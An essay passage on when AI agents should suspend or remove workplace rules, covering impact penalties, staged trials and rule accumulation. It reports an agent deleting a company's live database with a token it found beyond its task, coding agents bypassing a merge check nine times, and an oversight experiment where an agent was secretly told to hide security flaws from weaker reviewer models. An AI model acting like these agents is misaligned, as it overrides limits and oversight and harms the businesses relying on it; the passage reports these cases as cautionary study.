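The method also depends on its baseline, the situation with which the agent compares the results of its actions. When Turner and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped the pallet because it treated even changes already under way as damage. When they used the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent saved the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The relative reachability agent also used this second baseline, and Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed all five tests with their design choices.

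The paper's recommended baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This prevented both mistakes, but it would be awkward for an agent that changes rules, because once the agent has removed the payment delay, doing nothing means leaving it off. The agent receives no further penalty for the missing delay and may receive a new one for restoring it. The agent would therefore need a separate instruction to restore rules that turn out to be needed.

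The weight λ matters just as much. When it was too low, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. When it was above 1, the agent never completed a task by reaching its goal. Reaching the goal ended the session and made every other goal unattainable, so the adjusted reward was 1 − λ, which is negative, and the agent did better by staying away. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does useful work. This is easy in a simulation, but a company could lose money in finding out that the weight is too low.

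### Adjusting the penalty after violations

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May, propose adjusting the weight while the agent works. They also replace the calculated goals with scores from reviewers, which can be smaller AI models. The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness. One of them is always a safe default, such as leaving a rule in place.
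2. The reviewers score every action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for it and their scores for the default.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty.
4. The weight goes up if the action caused a violation and down slightly if it didn't:

new λ = old λ + η × (violation − α)

Here, a violation counts as 1 and a safe action as 0, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation.

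The paper proves that after *n* decisions,

violation rate ≤ α + [(λ* − λ₀) ÷ η + 1] ÷ n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is the weight at which the agent always chooses the default. If λ₀ is 0 and λ* is 1, the figures above guarantee a rate of at most 16% after 100 decisions and 6.1% after 1,000. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But the proof assumes that the default never causes a violation, that the reviewers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and that somebody reports each violation as soon as it happens. Overman and Bayati show that random errors and limited delays in the reports weaken the guarantee without destroying it.

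The researchers tested the method on 300 real software faults. A coding agent wrote three repairs for each fault. Half the time, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough repair. The default was the least thorough repair. Ten weaker models reviewed each repair after seeing only a few of the project's files.

| Accepted rate of flawed repairs | Actual rate | Repairs that passed the tests |
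|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rate stayed close to the target or below it, but a low target roughly halved the number of successful repairs. In a text-based adventure game scored for ethical violations, by contrast, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. With a 5% target, the violation rate was 6.2%, and Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few to reach the target.

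They also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Under the payment rule, for example, an agent might decide whether to waive the delay for each of 1,000 changes of bank details a year, with a target of at most 1% violations. If the rule is needed and the agent always waives it, 0.05% of its decisions lead to fraud. That is well within the target, but it costs the company $75,000 a year. If the agent always waived a needed second signature on stationery orders, 5% of the orders would be mistaken and the penalty would rise. The method therefore suits frequent small harms that people notice soon afterwards.

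### Making a rule easy to restore

An agent can make its changes easier to undo without calculating any penalty. It can suspend a rule instead of deleting it, for example by switching off the payment delay but leaving the code in place. Railway, which hosts software and databases, takes a similar approach to deletions. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes a 48-hour grace period before resources disappear.

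Two days is long enough to notice a missing database, but the harm from a missing rule can take much longer to appear. If the second signature is needed, there is about a 24% chance that a mistaken order will get through in the first 48 hours. If the payment delay is needed, the chance of a fraud in that time is about 0.3%. The agent should therefore keep what it needs to restore a rule for years, since a few settings and a paragraph of text take up almost no storage.

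The agent should save the old wording and all the related settings outside the system it is changing. For the payment rule, it should record how long the delay was, which cases it covered, who could override it, and that somebody had switched off the notice to suppliers. It should also record the date of the change and who approved it, and keep the record where a later session of the agent will look.

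The agent also needs to test that it can restore the rule. In *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, Tokar (2026) recounts how the software company GitLab lost its live database in 2017 when an engineer cleared a data directory while trying to rebuild a copy. GitLab then discovered that several of its backup systems were unusable, and recovered from a snapshot that happened to be six hours old. For the payment delay, an agent could switch the rule off and on again in a test system and check that a new change of bank details waits 24 hours. It should also decide in advance what to do with changes that the software accepts while the rule is off.

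Narrowing a change reduces the irreparable harm it can do. The agent could waive the delay only for suppliers whose next payment is below $500, so that a single fraudulent payment would cost much less than $150,000. The software should enforce that limit, because the agent might misjudge which payments qualify. The agent could also suspend the rule in stages.

### What restoring a rule leaves undone

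Restoring a rule protects the company only from then on, even if it takes seconds. Suppose the agent suspends a needed payment delay for a month. The company saves about $1,700 but has roughly a 4% chance of losing $150,000 to fraud, and switching the delay back on would not recover that money. Suspending a needed signature requirement for stationery orders for a month would lead to about four mistaken orders worth $160 in total, and the company could probably return some of the goods.

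People also adapt to a rule's absence. Staff may start promising suppliers that new bank details take effect the same day, then look for ways around the delay when it returns. Another department may write a program that pays suppliers within an hour of a change. Restoring the delay would break that program, and its owners would have a reason to object. The longer the rule is gone, the more disruptive it may be to restore, even though the setting is no harder to change.

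Changing some rules can cause immediate and permanent harm. If an agent suspends a ban on emailing customer records to outsiders, restoring the ban won't retrieve the copies that people have already sent.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. The forum post on option value more usefully treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could reverse them if they tried. An agent should estimate the reversibility of the possible harm as well as that of the rule change. By that standard, suspending the stationery rule is largely reversible and suspending the payment rule isn't, although each takes one change to a setting.

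### The PocketOS deletion

Deleting data can cause damage that remains even after the data is recovered. In April 2026, for example, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live data of PocketOS, which makes rental software, mainly for car rental firms. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the most detailed account the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

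According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it found mismatched login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the live database without asking for confirmation.

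When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect "staging only" and hadn't checked. It also listed the safety instructions it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested.

Crane wrote that the backups disappeared because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment company Stripe was still charging newer customers who had no account in the restored database, a mismatch he expected to take weeks to sort out.

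He wrote all of this before Railway recovered the recent data. Crane announced the recovery that Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. More than 30 hours had already passed since the deletion.

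Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and he says the customer got all its data back. He also says the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the control panel, whereas Crane believed they were gone. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore its recent data without Railway's help. The recovery probably reduced the mismatch with Stripe, but it came too late to prevent the rental firms' disruption on Saturday.

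Both accounts come from parties with an interest in who gets the blame, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. Information Age reports that some social media users blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access, and that Crane replied that the agent had found the token itself. Crane and Railway agree on the command and on how much access the token gave. Crane said Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, while Abdelwahab said narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the choice clear.

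The evidence about why the agent acted is much weaker. The agent gave its explanation when Crane questioned it after the deletion, and a language model can write a plausible explanation without an accurate record of what caused its behaviour. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advises caution about details from the chatbot. The agent may have assumed that the deletion would affect only the test system, but its later statement doesn't establish that.

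Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its control panel, but the older route the agent used skipped the delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the delay now applies to that route too. The delay protects customers even when an agent ignores its instructions, provided somebody notices the deletion in time.

In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reported a similar accident in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one. The backups recovered only part of the data.

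## Removing a rule on trial, in stages

An agent can suspend a rule for a trial period to find out whether anything goes wrong without it. The most useful evidence is a unique catch, which is a failure that the rule stopped and no other check would have stopped. A rule can stop many failures and have no unique catches if other checks would have stopped them all.

### The stages and the decision at each

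The first three stages expose nobody to harm, and the agent should stop as soon as one of them gives a clear answer.

1. Count the failures that the rule has stopped, as far back as the records go. If a needed rule would almost certainly have left entries and there are none, the agent may be able to propose removal without a trial.
2. Check which of those failures other checks also stopped. If the remaining unique catches were worth more than the rule costs, the rule stays.
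3. Run the procedure as if the rule were gone while leaving it in force. If only the rule stops some costly failure, the agent keeps it or proposes a narrower version.
4. Write down what will restore the rule and when the trial will end, and get the rule owner's approval. If nobody can name a sign of harm that would appear in time, the agent doesn't start the trial.
5. Suspend the rule for a small, random share of cases, and restore it if the agreed sign appears.
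6. Widen the share in steps, for example from 5% to 25% and then to all cases, as long as each step stays clean for the planned time.
7. Delete the rule last, once the trial is over and the rule owner has agreed.

Unique catches are hard to count when checks run one after another. If the second signatory refuses a stationery order, the order never reaches the monthly budget review, so nobody knows whether the review would have found the mistake. The agent could give the reviewer a copy of every order, including the refused ones, and compare the results. For the payment rule, the software could run all its other checks as soon as a request arrives, record the results, and still wait 24 hours. If a request passes those checks and the real supplier then objects to it, that counts as a unique catch for the delay. These comparisons take little effort, but they can't show how people would behave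 without the rule. Someone who knows nobody will sign after them may check an order more carefully, or may have been relying on the second signature all along.

The agent should base the condition for restoring a rule on what the rule costs. The second signature costs $1,000 a year and a mistaken order costs $40, so the signature pays for itself if it prevents 25 mistakes a year, or about two a month. If the trial produces more extra mistakes than that, the signature should return. A single attempted fraud should be enough to restore the payment rule. The software should also restore the rule automatically on the end date unless somebody decides otherwise, because a later session of the agent may have no record of the trial.

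The agent should choose the trial cases at random, because a trial that finds no problems is evidence only about cases like those it included. If the agent waives the payment delay only for suppliers it already trusts, it learns little about the effect of waiving it for others.

### A merge check with no unique catches

Christopher Meiklejohn builds Zabriskie, a social app for live music, mostly with coding agents that run Anthropic's Claude. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an instruction file of more than 500 lines in which each rule came from a past failure. For example, a ban on altering time-zone data was added after a conversion destroyed live records. The agents read these rules and broke them anyway, so he decided to enforce some of the rules in software.

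He built a merge check, a program that ran whenever an agent proposed a change to the shared code. Each change needed a permit file stating which files it could touch, how risky it was and which tests supported it. Riskier changes also needed a proof file, which the agent produced by running the tests and recording the results with a fingerprint that identified the exact version of the code. The check blocked any change if a required permit or proof file was missing or invalid.

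Agents bypassed or broke the check nine times, and one attempted repair locked everybody out. Then, during a concert in April, every page of the app went blank. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, explains that the permits were in order and the tests had passed, because the tests looked at the page while it was loading and the fault appeared only after it loaded. He undid three releases directly at the hosting company, since an ordinary reversal had to pass the merge check and the other tests first, and he didn't have ten minutes to spare.

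A week later, Meiklejohn looked up what the merge check had stopped. *The Tax on the Happy Path* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports four failures in the last hundred runs of his automated checks, which covered roughly a week. All four came from tests that separate jobs also ran on the same changes, and those jobs had failed too, for the same reasons. The check had never blocked a change for touching undeclared files or for its level of risk.

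The rule took more time as the amount of work grew. Whenever an agent updated a waiting change to match the shared code, the fingerprint no longer matched and the agent had to run all the tests again. The separate jobs then ran the same tests once more. In a busy week this could happen five or six times to one change, and the browser tests alone took several minutes each time.

Meiklejohn removed both versions of the check, including the one that ran before agents uploaded their work, and the matching rule in the agents' instructions. He left the ordinary tests in place. He kept the check's scripts and its accumulated permits and proofs to study, so he could probably restore the check without much trouble. The removal ended the repeated test runs, though he doesn't say how many hours or dollars this saved. He admits he had the information to remove the check weeks earlier.

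In a post on 3 May, Meiklejohn reported 22 notable agent failures in one week and 34 in the next, even though he added 52 safeguards over the same two weeks. He doesn't connect these failures with the removed check, and he gives no earlier count for comparison. In one failure, 543 tests passed on redesigned pages even though tapping the cards did nothing. The merge check would probably have let that change through, because it relied on the same kind of tests for proof.

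### What a hundred clean runs can rule out

Meiklejohn warned readers that a week was a small sample. Suppose a rule has a probability *p* of making a unique catch on any run. The chance of seeing none in *n* runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The rule of three therefore says that after *n* runs without an event,

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no unique catches in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which at Meiklejohn's pace would be three unique catches a week. The upper limit may be higher, since several runs probably belonged to the same change and so were not independent.

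Medical researchers use the rule of three when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers first discussed it in 1975. The rule also applies to subgroups. If a trial covers 1,000 orders without a mistake, the highest plausible mistake rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But if only 60 of those orders were large, the limit for large orders is 3/60, or 5%.

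The hundred runs are better evidence about some parts of the merge check than others. The check's proof files repeated tests that other jobs ran anyway, so it was clear from the design, without counting failures, that they could hardly have revealed anything new. No other job compared a change with its declared files, so the hundred runs are the only evidence about whether that comparison was useful. But agents may have stayed within their declared files because they knew a program would check. Meiklejohn could have dropped the proofs, which caused most of the burden, and kept the comparison.

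### A month without each of the invented rules

Suppose the agent suspends each of the two invented rules completely for 30 days and sees no harm. If a needed rule would have stopped *m* failures in that time on average, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the rule is needed = 0.3e^(−m) ÷ (0.3e^(−m) + 0.7)

| | Payment rule | Stationery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected in 30 days if the rule is needed | 0.041 | 4.1 |
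| Chance of a clean month even if the rule is needed | 96% | 1.6% |
| Probability that the rule is needed after a clean month | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| Time for a 95% chance of at least one failure if needed | 6 years | 22 days |

The month-long trial can't help the agent choose between keeping the payment delay and removing it for good. The agent would keep the delay after a fraud, and also after a clean month, because the probability that the delay is needed would still be 0.29, above the break-even probability of 0.27. The trial would also lose about $200 on average. Four clean months would bring the probability down to break-even, but even if the delay is needed, four months without it would be clean 85% of the time.

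For the stationery rule, the company gains an average of $33 during the trial. If a month passes without problems, permanently removing the rule is then worth about $986 a year.

These calculations assume that a rule stops either the stated number of failures or none. But the second signature might stop 30 mistakes a year instead of 50, and it pays for itself at 25. By the rule of three, after a month of about 82 orders without a mistake, the rate could still plausibly be 3.7%, or roughly 37 mistakes a year. To lower that limit to 25 a year, the agent would need 120 orders without a mistake, which would take about 44 days. The payment delay pays for itself if it stops one fraud in every 7,500 changes. To rule out that rate, the agent would need 22,500 changes without a fraud, which would take more than 22 years.

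Suspending a rule for only a tenth of cases cuts both the expected harm and the evidence to a tenth. The stationery trial would need about seven months instead of 22 days for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake, and the payment trial would need 60 years. Starting small is still worthwhile because some faults appear at once, such as a program that crashes when the signature is missing.

Old records can supply far more cases than a trial, and checking them puts nobody at risk. A complete ten-year log for the payment rule would cover about 10,000 changes of bank details. If it showed no stopped frauds, the probability that the delay is needed would fall below 0.01, as calculated earlier. To learn as much from a trial, the company would have to go without the delay for ten years, and it would lose about $750,000 to fraud if the delay was needed.

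The records are this informative only if somebody logged every objection and the delay didn't deter fraudsters. The conclusion also depends on assuming that a needed delay stops one fraud every two years. By the rule of three, 0.3 frauds a year is still plausible after 10,000 changes without a fraud, and that rate would cost $45,000 a year, enough to justify the delay. In the example, the company's log goes back only 90 days. The agent could search old emails for cancelled changes and ask the bank about past fraud attempts before anyone considers a trial.

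### Automated removal of unused code

Google, Meta and Uber have built systems that find unused code and propose deleting it. Most of the published figures come from the companies' own engineers. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) notes that earlier research contained little evidence of such removal on an industrial scale.

Norman (2023) describes Sensenmann, a Google system that uses build records to find code that no program includes, and a log to check when each internal program last ran. It doesn't count test runs as use, because Google's automatic tests would then keep all tested code forever. Engineers can list exceptions, such as programs that run where the log can't record them.

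Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, a system for removing dead code that combines a map of which code refers to which with records of actual use. SCARF also searches for names in plain text, in case other programs use the code in a way the map doesn't show. Earlier versions examined each piece of code separately. When engineers switched to analysing the whole map, the system removed nearly 50% more dead code from one of the company's largest codebases, partly because it could now find pieces that referred only to one another.

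Uber's Piranha tool removes feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users and off for others. According to *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020), a flag becomes a candidate for removal when everyone has the same setting and nobody has changed it for a period such as eight weeks.

| | Google's Sensenmann | Meta's SCARF | Uber's Piranha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of disuse | No program includes the code, or the program hasn't run for a long time | No references or recorded use | Same setting for everyone, with no recent changes |
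| Who approves | Engineers who review each proposal | Engineers, except in some programming languages where the system merges deletions by itself | By default, the person who created the flag |
| Published results | Over 1,000 proposals a week and nearly 5% of Google's C++ code deleted (April 2023) | Over 100 million lines deleted in more than 370,000 change requests over five years (October 2023) | About 2,000 flags removed (March 2020) |

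Norman reports an estimate that Google's system has saved tens of times as much maintenance work as it has required. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) found that over 14% of changes at Meta were explicitly devoted to improving code, and some of the company's larger projects delete accumulated dead code. Meta says that wrong deletions have sometimes reached its live products, but doesn't say how many. None of the companies reports an error rate, so their totals show that deletion on this scale is possible but not how often it goes wrong.

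Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) describes how engineers retire a product in stages. They notify users and give them time to download their data, then disable the product, and later delete its code and data. Meta's removal tool, SCARF, works out a safe order for the deletions, removing a program before the data it reads. Any recorded use blocks automatic deletion, but an engineer can decide that the remaining requests are too few to matter.

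An agent can copy the stages, but disuse is much weaker evidence against a rule than against code. Code that never runs usually has no effect, whereas a useful check may stay idle until something goes wrong. Uber had this difficulty with kill switches, flags that developers leave in place so they can turn off a faulty feature remotely. Piranha can mistake a kill switch for an abandoned flag, so Uber asks the flag's creator. But the creator may have changed teams or left the company, as Barik and colleagues point out.

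Whether something rarely used can be safely removed also depends partly on whether it can be rebuilt in time. Meta says that when a feature serves an event that takes place every few years, building a new one each time is usually better than maintaining the old code. A company could not wait to rebuild the payment delay, because by the time it knew it needed the delay, the money would be gone.

### Reasons a clean trial can mislead

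Rules that duplicate each other can all appear useless. Suppose staff make 50 mistaken orders a year. The second signature would stop all of them, the monthly budget review would stop 30, and a confirmation call from the supplier would stop the other 20. While all three checks are in force, none stops a mistake that the other two would miss. If the agent then removes all three, all 50 mistakes get through.

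The agent should therefore remove one rule at a time and count again. The order affects which rules it can drop. If it removes the signature first, it has to keep both the review and the call, but if it removes those two first, the signature stops all 50 mistakes by itself. The agent should compare the burden of each combination that still gives full protection, but ten rules already have 1,024 combinations, so a complete audit soon becomes infeasible as the number of rules grows.

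Deterrence may fade slowly. Staff who have written careful orders for years won't become careless on the day the second signature disappears. Suppose the rate of mistakes rises steadily from zero to 50 a year over twelve months. A needed rule would then have prevented 0.17 mistakes in the first month of the trial, instead of 4.1. A month without mistakes would lower the probability that the rule is needed only from 0.30 to 0.27, instead of to below 0.01. If the rule is needed, the trial would have to last about four months for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake. Fraudsters may need even longer to discover that a company has dropped its payment delay.

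The monitoring may also check for the wrong thing, as Meiklejohn's tests did when they passed when pages were blank. An agent that watched for failed payments during the payment trial would see nothing unusual, because a payment to a fraudster's account succeeds. The first sign might be a supplier asking weeks later why nobody has paid an invoice. The agent has to keep watching after the trial ends, for at least as long as suppliers normally take to complain.

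*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise advises medical researchers to ask, when a report finds no harm, how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked. If the agent's monitoring detects only half of all mistaken orders, then after a month with no detected mistakes, the probability that the second signature is needed falls to about 0.05, not 0.007. An agent can test its monitoring by arranging a few harmless mistakes, such as an order that the supplier has agreed to ignore, and checking whether they are detected.

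Suspending a rule may harm people whom nobody is monitoring. If the agent measures only head office's spending, it won't notice that a branch office is receiving the wrong supplies and paying to send them back. A supplier who loses a payment may complain to a sales contact who has never heard of the trial. Before suspending a rule, the agent should list everyone who could be harmed and find out where each of them would report a problem. If some of them have nowhere to report one, the agent should create a place or leave their cases out of the trial.

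### Who has to accept the risk

Meiklejohn could remove his merge check on his own authority because he had built it, owned the project and paid for the repeated tests. In most organisations, different people do these things, and a trial can harm people who never hear about it. The rule owner's approval is necessary, but someone else may bear the loss.

Inside an organisation, the agent can ask the people affected. Meta's system can identify each employee who uses an internal tool, so engineers can ask them if they agree to remove it. For the stationery trial, a message to the offices that place orders would probably be enough, since the company pays for any mistake and can often return the goods.

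Suppliers are in a different position in the payment trial, because if the company pays an impostor, the real supplier goes without its money while the two firms work out who bears the loss. The company could limit the trial to suppliers who choose same-day changes, but it would have to ask them through contact details already on file, since otherwise an impostor could agree on the supplier's behalf. It should also promise in advance to pay any supplier whose money goes to an impostor, and if it won't, it shouldn't expose suppliers to the risk.

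The finance manager may still have a good financial reason to accept a long trial. Suppose the company suspends the payment delay until the first fraud and then restores it for good. If the delay is useless, the company saves $200,000 over ten years. If it is needed, the first fraud comes after about two years on average, so the company saves about $40,000 and then loses $150,000. The expected result over ten years is

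(0.7 × $200,000) − (0.3 × $110,000) = **$107,000**

This is much better than removing the delay for good, because the company suffers only one fraud. But the company would learn that it needs the delay only after losing $150,000, which restoring the delay would not recover, and only if someone noticed the fraud and connected it with the missing delay. A large firm might reasonably accept that risk, but the agent should not accept it on the firm's behalf, particularly when its estimate of 0.3 is a guess.

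When asking to run a trial, the agent should state what share of cases the trial would cover, how long it would last, the largest plausible loss, who would bear that loss and what would end the trial. Approval of a trial does not authorise the agent to extend it or to delete the rule afterwards.

When an agent runs several trials at once, someone also has to approve the combined risk. Suspending a rule like the payment delay for a month carries about a 1.2% chance of a fraud, which the rule's owner might accept. If the agent suspends 20 such rules in the same month, with a different owner approving each, the company has about a 22% chance of at least one $150,000 loss. Each owner has approved only the risk from one rule, so the agent has to work out the combined risk and take it to a person with authority over all 20.

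## Keeping the rule when its purpose stays unknown

An agent may still not know what a rule is for after it has searched the records, asked everyone likely to remember, and found a trial too slow or too dangerous. The default to keeping is the policy of leaving the rule in place in that situation. Its defenders argue that the losses from changing the rule could be large, that the rule may contain lessons nobody can state, and that the damage would be hard to repair.

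### Large losses and small savings

The default suits the payment delay, because wrongly removing it costs the company nearly three times as much as needlessly keeping it. For the stationery rule, the two mistakes cost the same, so at a probability of 0.3 the agent should remove the rule.

A defender of the default can reply that an agent that doesn't know a rule's purpose also doesn't know how much harm the rule prevents. The second signature might prevent something worse than mistaken orders, such as an employee ordering equipment and reselling it. If the agent assigns a 1% chance to the signature preventing $200,000 of theft a year, removing it loses an average of $1,600 a year instead of gaining $400. Even a 0.2% chance would cancel the gain.

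This reply would justify keeping almost any rule, because an agent can always imagine a disaster that the rule prevents. It can also imagine disasters that the rule causes, such as a missing signature delaying an order for first-aid supplies. The agent should count an imagined harm only if it can describe how the harm would happen and how the rule would stop it. It can then check that description, for example by finding out whether the second signatory ever sees where the goods go. Anthropic lists refusing a reasonable request because of "possible but highly unlikely harms" as one sign that Claude is being overcautious.

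### Lessons that nobody can state

A rule can work even though nobody can explain it. Suppose many firms try different ways of paying suppliers. Firms that lose money to fraud change their procedures or close, and new firms copy the survivors. After a few decades, the usual procedure might include a delay that prevents fraud, although no employee knows that it does. Asking for a stated reason would then be the wrong way to decide whether to keep the delay.

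This argument works only if useless rules disappear faster than useful ones. Suppose somebody reviews the payment delay every year, with a 5% chance of removing it if it is useless and no chance if it is needed. A useless delay would last eleven years 57% of the time, so its survival would raise the probability that it is needed from 0.3 to 0.43. If the reviews stopped after two years, a useless delay would survive 90% of the time, and the probability would rise only to 0.32. (Both figures assume that the agent's estimate of 0.3 doesn't already allow for the rule's age.)

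The programmer Thorsten Ball, in *Who removes rules?*, explains why such reviews rarely happen. After something goes wrong, people add a rule to prevent a repeat, usually without an expiry date. Anyone who later proposes dropping the rule seems to want the problem to happen again. Ball argued for two years before his colleagues dropped an automatic check against single-letter names in code. His tax adviser and his mother, who works in construction, both told him that the authorities basically never remove rules in their fields. These are anecdotes, but where they hold, a rule's survival is mainly evidence that it is hard to remove.

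### Burke and the burden of proof

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who opposed the French Revolution, is usually cited for the view that breaking things is easier than repairing them. Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think tank American Compass, says Burke put the burden of proof on the innovator for this reason. Littlejohn traces the idea to the theologian Richard Hooker, who told sixteenth-century church reformers that they had to make the case for change because they wanted to destroy something already in force.

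Littlejohn writes about AI policy and thinks AI companies should have to justify the changes they bring to society. He also recalls a government adviser who drew the opposite conclusion from the same humility about what anyone can know. The adviser wanted to let the technology spread and then pass laws against whatever harms appeared.

Trying something and correcting it later is prudent only if correction is possible. It largely is for the second signature, but not for the payment delay. Burke's argument is therefore much stronger for rules that protect something slow or impossible to rebuild, such as suppliers' trust.

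The argument also doesn't settle how much proof is enough. Like Chesterton's advice taken literally, it would keep a rule forever once its rationale was lost. The standard it applies to innovators should also apply to the rule's author. An approval step that somebody added last month without giving a reason is itself an innovation, so an agent can reasonably protect it less than an old step that other departments have come to rely on.

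### What AI developers ask of agents

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude, for now, to keep "a strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior". In the case it discusses, Claude is working on a task when it finds evidence that the company using it is committing a large fraud. Anthropic gives several reasons for not acting alone:

- Claude may not know of an innocent explanation, or that somebody is already investigating.
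- It often can't verify what it has found, take time to reflect or consult a trusted colleague.
- Somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke it.
- Many copies may repeat the same mistake.
- A series of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion.

Anthropic prefers that Claude raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to proceed. Ideally, Claude does this before starting, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting.

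Except for planted evidence, these reasons also apply to an unexplained rule. An agent whose task is to cut steps can easily convince itself that a step is pointless. But "expected behavior" is a poor guide when a principal has asked for change, because people expect a streamlining agent to streamline. It is more useful to weigh harms as Anthropic advises Claude to, by considering how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect. By those standards, the agent has good reason to keep the payment delay and little reason to keep the second signature.

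The constitution also says Claude isn't the only safeguard against misuse and needn't act as the last line of defence. An agent that changes rules can rely on this less, because the rule it removes may be one of the other safeguards.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists controlling side effects among the ways an assistant can reduce the impact of its errors. In its explanation of the document, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". If an agent removed the payment delay to streamline the process, a fraud that followed would be a side effect. The agent can take precautions against a side effect it has thought of, but if it has no idea what the rule prevents, the only sure way to avoid the side effect is to keep the rule.

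### How unexplained instructions build up

Keeping one needless stationery rule costs $1,000 a year. An organisation does itself more harm if it keeps every rule it can't explain while continuing to add new ones. The best data on this come from the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public GitHub projects.

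A program split each version of a file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes of wording. On average, the number of instructions in a file rose by 226% over its lifetime. Apart from wholesale rewrites, updates added on average 4.7 more instructions than they removed. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and one file in ten had at least 131. But about 27% of the projects with several versions of a file ended with fewer instructions than they started with.

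Developers usually removed instructions in bulk. Of all disappearances, 67.2% happened in rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as updates that remove at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. He followed 52 files for ten updates before and after a rewrite. The rewrite cut the median file by 73.1%, and the file then grew by 4.8% per update, compared with 2.8% before. Ten updates later, it was still about 61% below its earlier size. In about 5% of their notes on these rewrites, developers said the file had become too long, and in none did they say it had stopped working.

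Except during rewrites, developers became less likely to delete an instruction as it got older. Chakrabarti attributes this to developers forgetting why the instruction is there. Only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that".

### Why the growth doesn't stop

Adding an instruction takes a minute, but deleting one safely can take much longer. Instructions can duplicate each other, so a maintainer who wanted to be certain about *n* of them would have to test all 2ⁿ combinations. For the median file, that is about 550 billion tests. A maintainer who knows why an instruction is there only needs to check whether the reason still holds.

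This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of ordinary pruning. A maintainer can delete one instruction, run the tests, restore it if something fails, then repeat with the next. With reliable tests, 39 rounds will usually produce a file from which no single instruction can be removed safely, though a shorter file may exist. Workplace rules are harder to prune because reliable tests are often missing or would take years, as with the payment delay. The single check also assumes the recorded reason is true and complete.

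Chakrabarti uses the cost of deletion to explain the growth. Suppose maintainers add *A* instructions at every update. They delete an older one only if somebody still knows its rationale and finds that it is no longer needed. If the chance that somebody knows falls by the same proportion at every update, the chance of deleting an instruction that is *a* updates old is

h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

Here, *s* is the chance that an instruction whose rationale is known turns out to be unnecessary, and *b* is the speed of forgetting. Chakrabarti estimates s = 0.072 and b = 0.222 from the GitHub data, which means that the chance of knowing the rationale halves about every three updates. An instruction therefore has a 5.8% chance of deletion at the first update after it appears, 4.6% at the second and 3.7% at the third. These chances shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 0.29, however many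 updates follow. The share of instructions that maintainers never delete is

S = (1 − 0.058) × (1 − 0.046) × (1 − 0.037) × … ≈ **0.745**

and after *t* updates the expected size of the file is roughly

size ≈ A × S × t

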